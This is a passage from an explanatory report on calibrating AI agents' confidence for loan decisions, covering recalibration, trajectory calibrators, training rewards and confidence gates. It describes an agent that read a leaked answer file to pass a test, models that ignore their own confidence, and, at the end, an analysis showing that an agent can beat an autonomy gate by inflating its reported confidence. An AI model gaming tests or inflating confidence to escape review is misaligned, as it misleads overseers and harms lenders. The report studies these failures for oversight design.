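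DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested Qwen3.5-9B. The model seldom underrated its ability to predict which loans LendingClub would approve, but it was only modestly better than chance at ranking LendingClub borrowers by how likely they were to repay. A lender would be taking a large risk if it treated the model's approval of a loan as a sign that the loan was safe.

### A test with known probabilities

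A borrower either defaults or doesn't, so lenders never observe the true chance for one loan. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, avoid this problem by inventing companies and the rule that decides whether each one defaults within a year. A company defaults when

cash generation + cash buffer + refinancing + R < debt service + principal due

R is a random adjustment that no model ever sees. Other features, such as the state of the economy and how much the company depends on a few customers, change the amounts on each side. The models read a short memo that describes some of these features in words, along with irrelevant details such as the number of employees. Since Dai and colleagues know how likely every combination of features is, they can calculate the exact chance of default for each memo:

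Pr(default | memo) = total probability of the combinations that fit the memo and end in default ÷ total probability of all the combinations that fit the memo

Of the companies, 21.1% default. Even a perfect forecaster would be wrong about 2.6% of all the companies if the memo included every main feature, because of the random adjustment. The lowest possible error rate rises to 10.8% if the memo leaves out the cash buffer, and to 16.7% if it also leaves out when the debts fall due. An agent should therefore be noticeably less sure when the memo is incomplete.

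The main comparison covered 16 models, each with 25 example memos and their outcomes. It used only memos without the cash buffer, so it doesn't show whether the models lower their confidence as more facts go missing. The score was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a stated probability q is from the true probability p:

KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The score is zero when a probability matches the truth and grows with the difference between them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest average score on the credit memos, so its probabilities were the closest to the truth.

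KL doesn't show the direction of an error. In one memo, a healthcare company with strong cash flow has a true default probability of 12.3%. A model that states 20% and one that states 6.7% both score about 0.02. The model that states 6.7% is too sure that the company will survive, so a lender relying on it would lose money on bad loans. The other model is too pessimistic, and a lender relying on it would turn away good business.

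Dai and colleagues also gave Jev and GPT-5.6 Luna between 0 and 50 example memos. Both gave better credit probabilities with more examples, and Jev improved more. But extra examples don't reliably help. On a similar test about peer review, Luna's average KL worsened from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50.

The credit task is about companies, and its researchers chose their own rule for default. The task can show which models estimate probabilities well from a written file, but their errors may be larger or smaller on consumer loans.

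### How far the claim holds

There is evidence that several models overrate their ability to predict a lender's past decisions, but not that agents in general are overconfident about loans. GPT-5-mini, for example, underrated itself by a wide margin on at least one group of applications. For predictions of repayment, there is evidence of poor calibration and weak ranking, but these studies don't establish that confidence is usually too high. The case for overconfidence is much stronger on the coding tasks that Kaddour and colleagues studied, where almost every estimate was above the true success rate.

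Four of these five studies used historical records and the fifth, ProbabilityBench, used simulated companies, so none tested a model on live loan applications. Lenders may have unpublished results from their own use of agents.

The tests were also simpler than the work an agent would do at a lender. The models mostly read a prepared summary and answered one or two questions. They didn't collect documents, reconcile payslips or make a payment. Errors could build up over those steps, so an agent's overconfidence could be greater than these studies suggest.

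Historical data can also hide a model's overconfidence if the outcomes were in its training data. Three of the five studies used LendingClub records, which have been public for years and may have been included. Ren and colleagues doubt that the models they tested had memorised individual rows, because the models did poorly at filling in many other columns of the same datasets, but they can't rule out subtler effects.

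Leaked answers can make an agent's predictions look more accurate than they are. Dai and colleagues asked an agent to write a program that predicts company defaults, and gave it a file with the answers to the test. One of its programs looked up the answers and got every case right. Measured against the true probabilities, the program's expected accuracy was 96.1%, below the 97.5% that a perfect forecaster would achieve on those cases. When the researchers removed the file, the program's accuracy on the same test fell to 83.8%. A lending agent that had partly memorised old loans would likewise look more accurate on past loans than on new applicants. A lender that compared the agent's confidence with that inflated accuracy would underestimate its overconfidence.

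## Which methods correct an agent's confidence?

A deployer can correct an agent's confidence in four main ways. It can adjust the stated figures using past results, calculate new ones from the record of each run, train the agent to state better ones, or switch to a model built to return probabilities. Changing the prompt can also lower confidence, as asking the agent to look for bugs did in Kaddour's coding study, but this doesn't ensure that the new figures match the agent's actual accuracy.

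### Recalibration on past results

Recalibration replaces the confidence an agent states with the accuracy it has achieved at that level of confidence. The imaginary lender already has the agent's stated confidence and the officer's decision for 1,000 files. It fits a curve to this data, and ordinary software uses the curve to adjust the agent's stated confidence in each new decision, without changing the agent.

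Two common versions, Platt scaling and temperature scaling, work with log-odds:

logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

This is 0 for a confidence of 50%, 1.39 for 80% and 2.94 for 95%. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability. Platt scaling fits a slope a and an offset b:

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Temperature scaling fits a single number, the temperature T:

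corrected confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)

A temperature above 1 moves every confidence figure towards 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves it away. Both methods use the parameter values that minimize log loss, the average of −ln(q) over past decisions, where q is the probability the curve gave to what happened.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular shape of curve. It looks for the corrected values g(c) that minimize

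Σ (zᵢ − g(cᵢ))²

on the condition that g(c) never falls as c rises. As before, zᵢ is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. If accuracy already rises with confidence, the corrected value at each level is simply the accuracy there. If it doesn't, the method merges the levels that are out of order. Suppose 78 of the lender's 100 files at 60% had been correct, which would be better than the 75% accuracy of the files at 80%. Isotonic regression would give both groups (225 + 78) ÷ 400, or about 76%.

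For the lender's real figures, Platt scaling gives a = 0.42 and b = 0.44, which lowers a stated 95% to σ(0.42 × 2.94 + 0.44), or 84%. Temperature scaling gives T = 1.67.

| Stated confidence | Actual accuracy | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84% | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| 80% | 75% | 74% | 70% | 75% |
| 60% | 62% | 65% | 56% | 62% |
| ECE (0.083 before correction) | | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0 |

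These expected calibration errors (ECEs) are misleadingly low because they were measured on the same decisions used to fit the curves. Isotonic regression would have an ECE of zero here even if the three accuracies were partly due to luck. The lender should fit the curve on some of its files and measure the error on others.

Temperature scaling does worst because it has only one number to adjust. It lowers the 60% figure to 56%, although the agent was already slightly underconfident there. It also can't move a figure across 50%, since dividing log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign. This is a problem for agents that usually fail, such as Kaddour's coding agents. An agent that states 70% but succeeds a quarter of the time also needs an offset, which Platt scaling provides.

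These corrections don't make it easier to find the agent's mistakes. A correction curve that always rises keeps decisions in the same order of confidence, so the lender's AUROC stays at 0.60. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC a little by merging confidence levels, and Platt scaling would reverse the order if the fitted slope were negative. Isotonic regression does improve the Brier score, from 0.1685 to 0.1604, because it removes the part of the score that comes from miscalibration.

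In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied temperature scaling to three small models that answer questions by searching. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by between 0.025 and 0.072 across nine combinations of model and question set, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, didn't change in any of them. The researchers fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it, so the drop in ECE is weak evidence of what a fitted curve could do.

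Platt and temperature scaling need only enough data to estimate one or two numbers. Isotonic regression estimates a value for each level of confidence, so its estimate is unreliable for a small group, such as the lender's 100 files at 60%. If the agent began to state 99%, a level it had never used before, isotonic regression would normally return 84%, the value for the highest level in the past data. Platt scaling would return between 91% and 92%, with no past decisions at 99% to support that figure.

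A recalibration curve is valid only for the conditions in which the lender collected the data used to fit it. Suppose the lender starts to accept self-employed applicants, whose income is harder to verify, and accuracy on files rated at 95% falls to 74%. The curve still returns 84% for those files, which is ten points too high. A new prompt can make the corrected figures too low. If it led the agent to state 85% on the files it used to rate at 95%, without changing its decisions, the Platt curve would return 76%, although the agent would still be right on 84% of those files.

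A change of model has the same effect, and the deployer may not know about it. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested Jev, the hosted model that also scored loan applicants in JevRisk, and repeated the test five days later. Its decisions changed on 3.7% of the 2,783 test cases. A lender that relies on a hosted model should therefore keep sending a random sample of files to officers, and refit the curve when corrected confidence no longer matches accuracy.

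### Calibrators that read the whole run

A recalibration curve uses one number per decision. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes a method from Salesforce, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), that instead uses the probabilities of all the tokens the agent generated during a run. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in a run.

The method first summarizes each run with 48 features:

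- Nineteen measure how confidence changes, such as the difference in average token probability between the first step and the last.
- Fourteen describe the first and last steps on their own.
- Ten measure how steady the token probabilities are over the run.
- Five concern length, such as the number of steps and the average number of tokens in each.

It then combines the features x in a logistic model with weights w and an offset b:

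confidence = σ(w · x + b)

To fit the weights, a deployer needs past runs that it has marked as successes or failures. One version keeps all 48 features, and a reduced version sets the weights of the less useful ones to zero. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because runs are expensive to collect. When they trained neural networks on 100 to 400 runs, the results varied much more.

They tested HTC on eight benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, science and general assistant tasks, with 500 runs on most of them. The table compares the reduced version with the agent's stated confidence and with the average token probability in the agent's last step after temperature scaling. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

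| | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Last step, temperature scaled | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| HTC, reduced | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

HTC's clearest benefit is that it better separates right answers from wrong ones on SimpleQA and GPQA, which recalibration alone couldn't have achieved. In one SimpleQA run, an agent answered that Barcelona took no corners in a 2006 match, but the correct number was three. The agent's average token probability in the last step was 0.75, while HTC gave the answer a 12% chance of being right.

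The large drop in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive because agents fail most of these questions and temperature scaling can't bring a high confidence below 50%. Two different token measures had almost the same ECE after temperature scaling (0.436 and 0.433), as would be expected if it had moved both to about 50%. Platt scaling would probably have closed much of the gap. HTC's AUROC on this benchmark was only 0.016 higher than that of the temperature-scaled confidence.

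Across all eight benchmarks, the reduced version's ECE ranged from 0.031 to 0.142 and its AUROC from 0.644 to 0.816. Another AI model marked the answers and disagreed with human experts 5% to 10% of the time. An ECE of 0.03 is smaller than that disagreement rate, so differences between very low ECE scores may not mean much.

When Zhang and colleagues combined seven benchmarks, the full version reached an AUROC of 0.843, higher than on any single one. This is probably partly because it distinguishes easy benchmarks from hard ones. The five length features alone reached 0.783, and run length also predicted success better than the agent's confidence did on the household chores. A lender with one kind of application should expect results closer to those for single benchmarks.

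HTC sometimes works on tasks it wasn't trained on. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, which was better than the 0.082 from one trained on HotpotQA itself. But a calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.031 for one trained there. The two ranked the runs about equally well (AUROC of 0.645 and 0.644), but the MMLU-Pro calibrator had learned its level of confidence from questions that agents usually get right. A deployer might need only a small sample of new results to correct that level.

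Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, the set of assistant tasks that Rabanser used. The general calibrator had a better ECE than one trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142) but a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). The test used only GAIA's 165 validation tasks, so neither result is very precise.

The calculation takes less than ten milliseconds for a run of 2,000 tokens. The main obstacle is that token probabilities aren't available for many leading models. HTC also produces its result only after the run ends. This suits a lender whose agent finishes its assessment before sending any money, but is too late for an agent that makes payments along the way. Zhang and colleagues suggest a version for unfinished runs but haven't tested one.

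### Training the agent to state better figures

Training can change the confidence an agent states if the reward depends on how well that confidence matches the result. The form of the reward matters. Suppose an agent has a chance p of being right and states confidence c. One reward based on the Brier score is 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average reward is

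p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent controls only the last term, which is zero when c = p, so it earns the most on average by stating its true chance. An agent whose true chance is 84% earns an average of 0.866 if it states 84% and 0.854 if it states 95%.

A reward that looks as reasonable as the Brier score can still encourage an agent to exaggerate its confidence. One example is 1 − |c − Y|, where c is the agent's stated confidence and Y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that succeeds 84% of the time earns 0.731 on average if it states 84%, but 0.84 if it states 100%. The absolute difference, unlike the Brier score, is therefore not a proper scoring rule.

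#### Search tools and code tools

Xuan and colleagues first examined how tools affect confidence, using Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They tested the model in three settings: without tools, with a prompt to use tools, and after training to use tools. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

| Questions | Tool | No tools | Prompted to use tools | Trained to use tools |
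|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because code returns an error message when something breaks, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the agent mistakes finding a page for finding the answer. This is plausible but unproven. The search questions were factual and the code questions mathematical, so the type of question may explain some of the difference. Even with code, the model was at least 87% confident in its wrong answers.

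A lending agent does both kinds of work. It looks up credit files and calculates whether repayments are affordable. If it misreads a payslip, the calculation will still run without an error, so code tools wouldn't protect the lender from that mistake.

#### Rewarding accuracy and confidence together

An agent trained only for honest confidence could do well by failing every task and saying so. Xuan and colleagues therefore tested rewards that also count correct answers. One gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty:

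reward = Y − λ(c − Y)²

With λ = 1, this improved calibration a great deal but often lowered accuracy. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-3B's ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.091 while its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. Under this reward, an answer given with zero confidence earns nothing, whether it is right or wrong. An agent that states its true chance p of being right earns p² on average, so its incentive to improve is weakest on the hardest questions. Raising that chance from 10% to 20% gains it only 0.03 points, compared with 0.10 if accuracy alone counted.

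Their alternative keeps the two outcomes apart. A correct answer earns 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − c)²], which is never below 1, and a wrong answer earns −β₂c², which is never above 0. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence matters in each case. They need to be equal for the reward to favour honesty, because the best confidence to state is

c = β₁p / [β₁p + β₂(1 − p)]

If β₂ were twice β₁, an agent with an 84% chance of being right would do best to state 72%.

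This reward lowered ECE for all three models on all three sets of search questions and raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10. Accuracy rose in six of the nine combinations, by as much as eight points, and fell by less than a point in the other three. The agents therefore became both less confident overall and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement held on an unfamiliar set of questions, and Xuan and colleagues report that it also held when a live web search replaced the copy of Wikipedia used in training.

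Large errors remained, with ECE still between 0.24 and 0.33 on the two sets of questions used for training. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, the same method lowered Qwen2.5-3B's ECE from 0.692 to 0.573, which is far too high for practical use. All the models had between three and seven billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that most deployers use.

#### Rewarding confidence in the final outcome

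*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step its chance of completing the whole task. The agent attempted each task six times, and the result of each attempt served as the correct answer for every estimate made during it. The main live experiment used household chores in a text game, with 120 rounds of four tasks, or 2,880 attempts.

Four versions of the reward lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Most of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have had an ECE near zero without being able to tell successful attempts from failed ones.

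Training also improved the agent's ability to predict success, raising AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of early steps where the agent was most confident, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training, compared with 56% to 66% afterwards. But the agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail. When it attempted the same task several times, it was no better than before at telling successful attempts from failed ones. In a second text game, it improved at this, but only in the first few steps.

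Such an agent could help a lender identify difficult files before the agent starts work, but it would be less useful for noticing that an assessment of an ordinary file had gone wrong.

The exact form of the reward seemed to matter little in tests on recorded shopping tasks. Six forms, including the absolute difference, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping margins of error. This doesn't show that the absolute difference is safe to use, because AUROC can't detect exaggerated confidence if the scores stay in the right order.

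Training can also make other signals of confidence less reliable. Before training on recorded tasks, the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three test environments. After training, they became much more extreme and predicted success worse than chance in two of the environments. A deployer that retrains an agent would have to refit any calibrator that relies on token probabilities, including HTC.

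### Models built to return probabilities

Some newer models return probabilities instead of text. A deployer sends the current situation and a list of possible actions, and the model gives each action a probability. Software then picks the most likely action, or escalates if that action's probability is too low. Jev and OpenAI Decisions both work this way. The deployer doesn't have to train anything, but it still needs checked decisions to find out whether the probabilities are reliable.

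Li and colleagues compared seventeen systems on decisions from text games, customer service, web browsing and coding. Fourteen were models or setups made for this purpose, and three were ordinary language models whose token probabilities served as confidence. The researchers counted an action as correct if it was on a list of acceptable next steps.

Excluding two systems with very low accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 2.6% for Cygnet to 26.6% for Vega-27B, with Jev at 6.8%. Cygnet is a setup that reads probabilities from an unmodified Gemma model and includes a calibration step.

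| System | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vega-27B | 51% | 78% | −27 points |
| Kev-9B | 47% | 62% | −15 points |
| Clef-27B | 66% | 76% | −10 points |
| Torchcast-27B | 70% | 69% | +1 point |
| Gemma-4-31B (ordinary language model) | 98% | 79% | +19 points |

OpenAI Decisions, Eikos-27B and Decider-chat-31B were also underconfident. A deployer using their raw confidence figures would send many good decisions to reviewers, but almost none if it used Gemma's.

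Some of the underconfidence may come from the test. If two actions are equally good, a sensible model gives each about 50%, but whichever it picks counts as correct. This wouldn't happen with a choice between approving and rejecting a loan, so a lender might find these models less underconfident than the table suggests.

For both Vega and Gemma, ECE is almost the same size as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. This happens only when nearly all the calibration errors are in the same direction, and recalibration can correct such errors fairly easily.

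Well-calibrated models didn't always make good decisions. On the main set of test cases, Cygnet was right 68% of the time, Eikos-27B 80%, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a model that reasons before it answers, 88%. Li and colleagues left GPT-6.1 Sol out of the calibration comparison because it output its probabilities as text.

Jev's confidence helped identify decisions worth rechecking. In one experiment, the correct action followed from a short list of rules, and Jev chose it 79% of the time. When Jev's confidence was below 70%, Li and colleagues asked it separate questions about the relevant facts and gave it back its answers. This raised accuracy to 93% and required a second request in 38% of cases.

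The probabilities refer only to the next action, not to the whole task. The test also used recorded situations, so it couldn't measure how well calibrated an agent remains after it makes a mistake and has to deal with the consequences.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it costs | What access it needs | What happens when conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | A sample of checked decisions | Stated confidence | The level can become wrong until the deployer refits the curve |
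| HTC | A few hundred checked runs | Token probabilities at every step | Ranking may survive when the level doesn't |
| Training | Thousands of runs in the outcome-based experiment, plus computing time | Permission and tools to train the model | Gains carried over to new search questions, but evidence comes from small models |
| Decision models | $0.13 per 1,000 decisions for Jev and $0.29 for OpenAI Decisions | None beyond the service itself | Decisions can shift without notice, and the model may miss a relevant change |

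The last entry for decision models comes from a test by Li and colleagues, who edited one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. Jev, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every question about the edited records correctly, but switched actions in only 22% to 57% of cases. At a lender, a similar model might correctly report that an applicant's income had fallen below the minimum and still approve the loan. It is safer to enforce rules that clear with ordinary code.

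Nobody has compared all four approaches on the same agent and the same tasks, so their ECEs can't show which is best. A lender could also combine them, using HTC or a decision model to better rank the agent's answers by how likely they are to be right, then recalibrating the scores on its own files so that they match how often the agent is right.

Recalibration is the obvious first step for the imaginary lender, since it already has the data. But under the corrected figures, every file would still go to an officer. If another method picked out a safer group of files, the lender would have to check at least 59 of them without finding a mistake before it could say, with 95% statistical confidence, that the agent is right on at least 95% of the group.

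## Can an agent's own confidence decide what it is allowed to do?

The simplest way to set an agent's authority is to let it act alone when its stated confidence reaches the escalation threshold and have it escalate otherwise. The imaginary lender did this when it let its agent decide the 600 files rated at 95%. The rule lost money because the agent was right on only 84% of them. Recalibration would correct the 95% figure, but agents may not act on the confidence they state, and an agent may learn to state whatever confidence allows it to act alone.

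Much depends on whether the agent or separate software applies the threshold. The lender could tell the agent what a mistake costs and let it decide when to escalate. Or the lender could use a gate, ordinary software that compares the agent's confidence figure with the threshold and blocks the action if the figure is too low.

### Do agents act on what they say?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models become more cautious when mistakes cost more. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and writing "ABSTAIN" earned nothing. The researchers varied λ up to 100. A model with confidence c would earn c − (1 − c)λ points on average by answering, so it should answer only when

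c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

This threshold is 50% when λ is 1, about 91% when λ is 10, and 99% when λ is 100.

The ten models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, one of which reasons before it answers. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Separate model calls extracted the decision and the confidence from each reply and graded the answer. The model under test received neither the threshold nor feedback on whether its answers were right.

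Average confidence stayed almost flat as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, which is reasonable because the penalty doesn't affect a model's chance of being right. But the models' decisions hardly changed either. On Humanity's Last Exam, they kept answering nearly every question, even at penalties where, given their stated confidence, they should have abstained. With penalties of 10 or more, the share of decisions consistent with the model's stated confidence ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even 62% isn't evidence of caution, because a model that always states 100% confidence is consistent when it answers every question.

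The researchers checked two other explanations. They looked at whether the confidence figures became less reliable under high penalties, and found that their calibration and ranking of answers stayed about the same. To check whether the models had misunderstood the task, they used a second prompt that told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if they weren't confident enough. It made almost no difference.

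Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, counting any answer with confidence below it as an abstention. The table shows some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. The score is the average number of points divided by 1 + λ. A model that answers everything scores its accuracy minus the threshold, and a model that never answers scores zero.

| Model | Average confidence | Score when the model decides | Score with the threshold applied from outside |
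|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |

The outside threshold raised the scores of all ten models, by between 0.31 and 0.69. But every score was still below zero, so each model would have done better by never answering. Much of the gain came from answering less often, and the models were so overconfident that many wrong answers still cleared the threshold. On GPQA, where calibration was better, the outside threshold brought eight of the ten models to within 0.03 of zero, three of them slightly above it. The only score it lowered was GPT-5-nano's on the school mathematics problems, where the model was underconfident and the threshold blocked correct answers.

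The prompt may have encouraged the models to answer rather than abstain, because both versions told them to "provide your best answer" and mentioned abstention only as an alternative. The test also used single questions rather than tasks with tools, and all ten models date from 2025.

In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, GPT-5-mini did respond to how serious a mistake would be. It made its prediction first, then chose in a separate step whether to escalate. The separate step may have helped, but the tests differed in other ways too.

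*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also reports contrary evidence that models use an internal sense of confidence to decide whether to abstain. In one phase, the researchers told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given threshold, and varied that threshold. Wang and colleagues instead gave models only a penalty and left them to work out the threshold. Both results could be right if models can follow a threshold but seldom derive one. In that case, a deployer that relies on the agent's judgement should at least calculate the threshold itself.

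A model can act in line with its stated confidence and still be wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that stated confidence and later decisions to keep or withhold an answer reflect the same internal state, which depends more on the model's commitment to the answer than on whether the answer is right. If so, a gate based on stated confidence would tend to pass the answers a model is least likely to withdraw, including some wrong ones.

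### When evidence changes the decision but not the confidence

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions that nobody could answer in advance, such as whether a stock would close higher in ten trading days. The 40 cases, half rises and half falls, all came from after the models' training data ended. A model could answer with a probability, search the web or decline. Aggarwal told the models in the prompt that a search could not return information about the future, so the right choice was to decline.

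The models were given the same questions with different amounts of evidence. The fullest set of evidence was a professional-looking panel of trading indicators, including moving averages, trading volume and a label for the state of the market.

| Evidence shown | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| Full panel | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different stock | 3.5% |

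The full panel raised the share of questions that models answered by 48 percentage points, but it barely raised their stated confidence. The average distance between the stated probability and 50% rose from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

Comparing the average probabilities may not show how confidence changed on the same questions, because the prompt required a probability only when a model chose to answer. The averages seem to come from about 30 answers without evidence and about 260 with the full panel.

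The controls are more convincing. Models rejected a panel that plainly belonged to a different stock, so a display of figures isn't enough by itself. A related experiment on cryptocurrency, sport and weather also included questions that the same panels could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. The models answered nearly all of these, with one mistake in 859 answers, so they could read the panels.

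Aggarwal also told the models to decide whether a question was predictable before choosing what to do. This cut the share of full-panel questions they answered from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent only reduced it to 47.6%. With the predictability instruction, the models called 90% of the full-panel questions unpredictable. Across the bare and full-panel conditions, they answered 0.4% of the questions they had labelled that way. They could evidently recognise that a question was unpredictable, but usually didn't consider this unless the prompt made them.

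#### Real and invented panels

A separate experiment on 24 events tested whether the models were responding to the information in the panel or only to its appearance. In one version, six indicators came from the same asset on an earlier date. In another, the asset's name was correct but every figure was wrong. The wrong figures were consistent with each other, so a model couldn't detect the substitution by checking the arithmetic.

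Models answered 37.6% of the time with the real panel, 38.3% with the false indicators and 36.8% with the wholly invented panel. The rate with the invented panel was 0.8 points lower than with the real one, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.5 points lower to 2.7 points higher. With a shorter display, models answered 24.5% of the time. The paper sometimes describes this baseline as having no panel, but its methods list a price, a recent change and two indicators, so the experiment compares a long display with a short one.

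Three Claude models produced nearly all of the increase in these averages. They answered 1.4% of the time with the short display and 40.3% with either the real or the wholly invented panel. Three other models answered almost every time, whichever display they were given. Four never answered, though one of those mostly returned text that the researcher's software couldn't read.

A model's behaviour on one set of questions didn't predict its behaviour on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45.8% of the questions with real panels in this experiment, but none of the questions with the heaviest evidence in the cryptocurrency, sport and weather tests. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 12.5% of the first set and 86.1% of the second. A deployer that tests an agent on one kind of file should be wary of extending its authority to another kind.

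Loan files also contain many figures, and pages of neat but irrelevant account data might lead an agent to approve an application without asking for a missing payslip. This is only a possibility, because the experiment covered unpredictable questions and repayment is partly predictable. The study is also a preprint by a single independent researcher.

#### What a gate would have stopped

A confidence gate would have prevented most of these unjustified answers. With the full panel, only 7.5% of decisions were answers with a probability of at least 65% or at most 35%, so a gate requiring 65% confidence would have blocked about six in seven of the answers. It would have worked by overriding the models' unreliable decisions to act.

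The probabilities would have been a poor guide to the remaining answers. When Aggarwal ranked the 257 full-panel answers by their stated probability of a rise, the AUROC was 0.346, which is worse than chance. When models gave a rise a 55% to 65% chance, it happened 35% of the time. These poor results are partly due to the questions, which Aggarwal chose because they were nearly unpredictable. The models mostly followed recent price movements, which pointed the wrong way in these 40 cases.

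Training can teach an agent to decline instead. Aggarwal trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Afterwards it answered none of the original 40 questions at any level of evidence, but still answered questions that the evidence could settle. But the training was fragile. When the reply format left no room for reasoning, accuracy on answerable questions fell from at least about 89% to between 46% and 78%, depending on the training run. One run with a slightly smaller training set gave a probability for all 48 of the unpredictable cryptocurrency and weather questions. A deployer that relies on a trained agent to decide when to decline could undo the training just by changing the reply format.

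### Why an agent might inflate its confidence

A gate solves the problem of agents that ignore their own confidence, but it also makes a high figure valuable. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an agent that has to state its confidence before a gate decides whether it can act. They consider three aims:

- Helpfulness means choosing the action with the highest task reward.
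- Calibration means reporting the true chance of success for each action.
- Autonomy means acting without approval.

Suppose an agent may act without permission only when the chance of success it reports meets a threshold. If its best action on some tasks has a true chance of success below that threshold, the agent can't always choose the best action, report its confidence accurately, and act without permission. On those tasks, an accurate report would block the best action. With a simple threshold, the agent can achieve any two of these goals. It can report honestly and ask for permission to take the best action, exaggerate its confidence and take that action, or choose a safer, less useful action that it can honestly report as meeting the threshold.

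The paper's definition of calibration applies to each task separately, unlike the usual one. An agent that gets past the gate by reporting its average accuracy on every file therefore doesn't count as calibrated.

The impossibility is almost a restatement of what a gate does, since honest reports below the threshold are exactly what it should block. The result about incentives is more useful. Suppose training rewards an agent both for calibration and for acting alone. Let p be its true chance of success, r the confidence it reports and t the threshold. R is the task reward it receives if the gate lets it act, and w_C and w_A are the weights on calibration and autonomy. With the Brier score, its average reward is

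−w_C(r − p)² + w_A R if r ≥ t

−w_C(r − p)² if r < t

This leaves out a term that depends only on p, because the agent's report can't change it.

When p is below t, an honest report of r = p earns zero, since it has no calibration penalty but the gate blocks the action. To get through, the agent has to report at least t. Reporting more than t only increases the penalty, so the best inflated report is exactly t, which earns

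w_A R − w_C(t − p)²

The agent therefore gains by inflating whenever

w_C(t − p)² < w_A R

On the lender's top group of files, p is 0.84 and t is 0.95, so (t − p)² = 0.11² = 0.0121. If R is 1 and the two weights are equal, an honest report of 84% scores zero and a report of 95% scores 1 − 0.0121 = 0.9879. Calibration would need about 83 times as much weight as autonomy for the honest report to score at least as well, because the Brier penalty for an 11-point exaggeration is very small compared with the reward for completing a task.

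The agent needs a larger incentive to inflate its confidence in the other two groups. Their accuracies are 75% and 62%, so the squared distances are 0.04 and 0.1089. If autonomy has a quarter of the weight of calibration and R is 1, the agent gains by inflating its confidence in all three groups, and it reports 95% on all 1,000 files. A gate that used those reports without adjusting them would pass every file, and the 209 mistakes would cost the lender $209,000. The AUROC would fall from 0.60 to 0.50 because all the reports would be the same.

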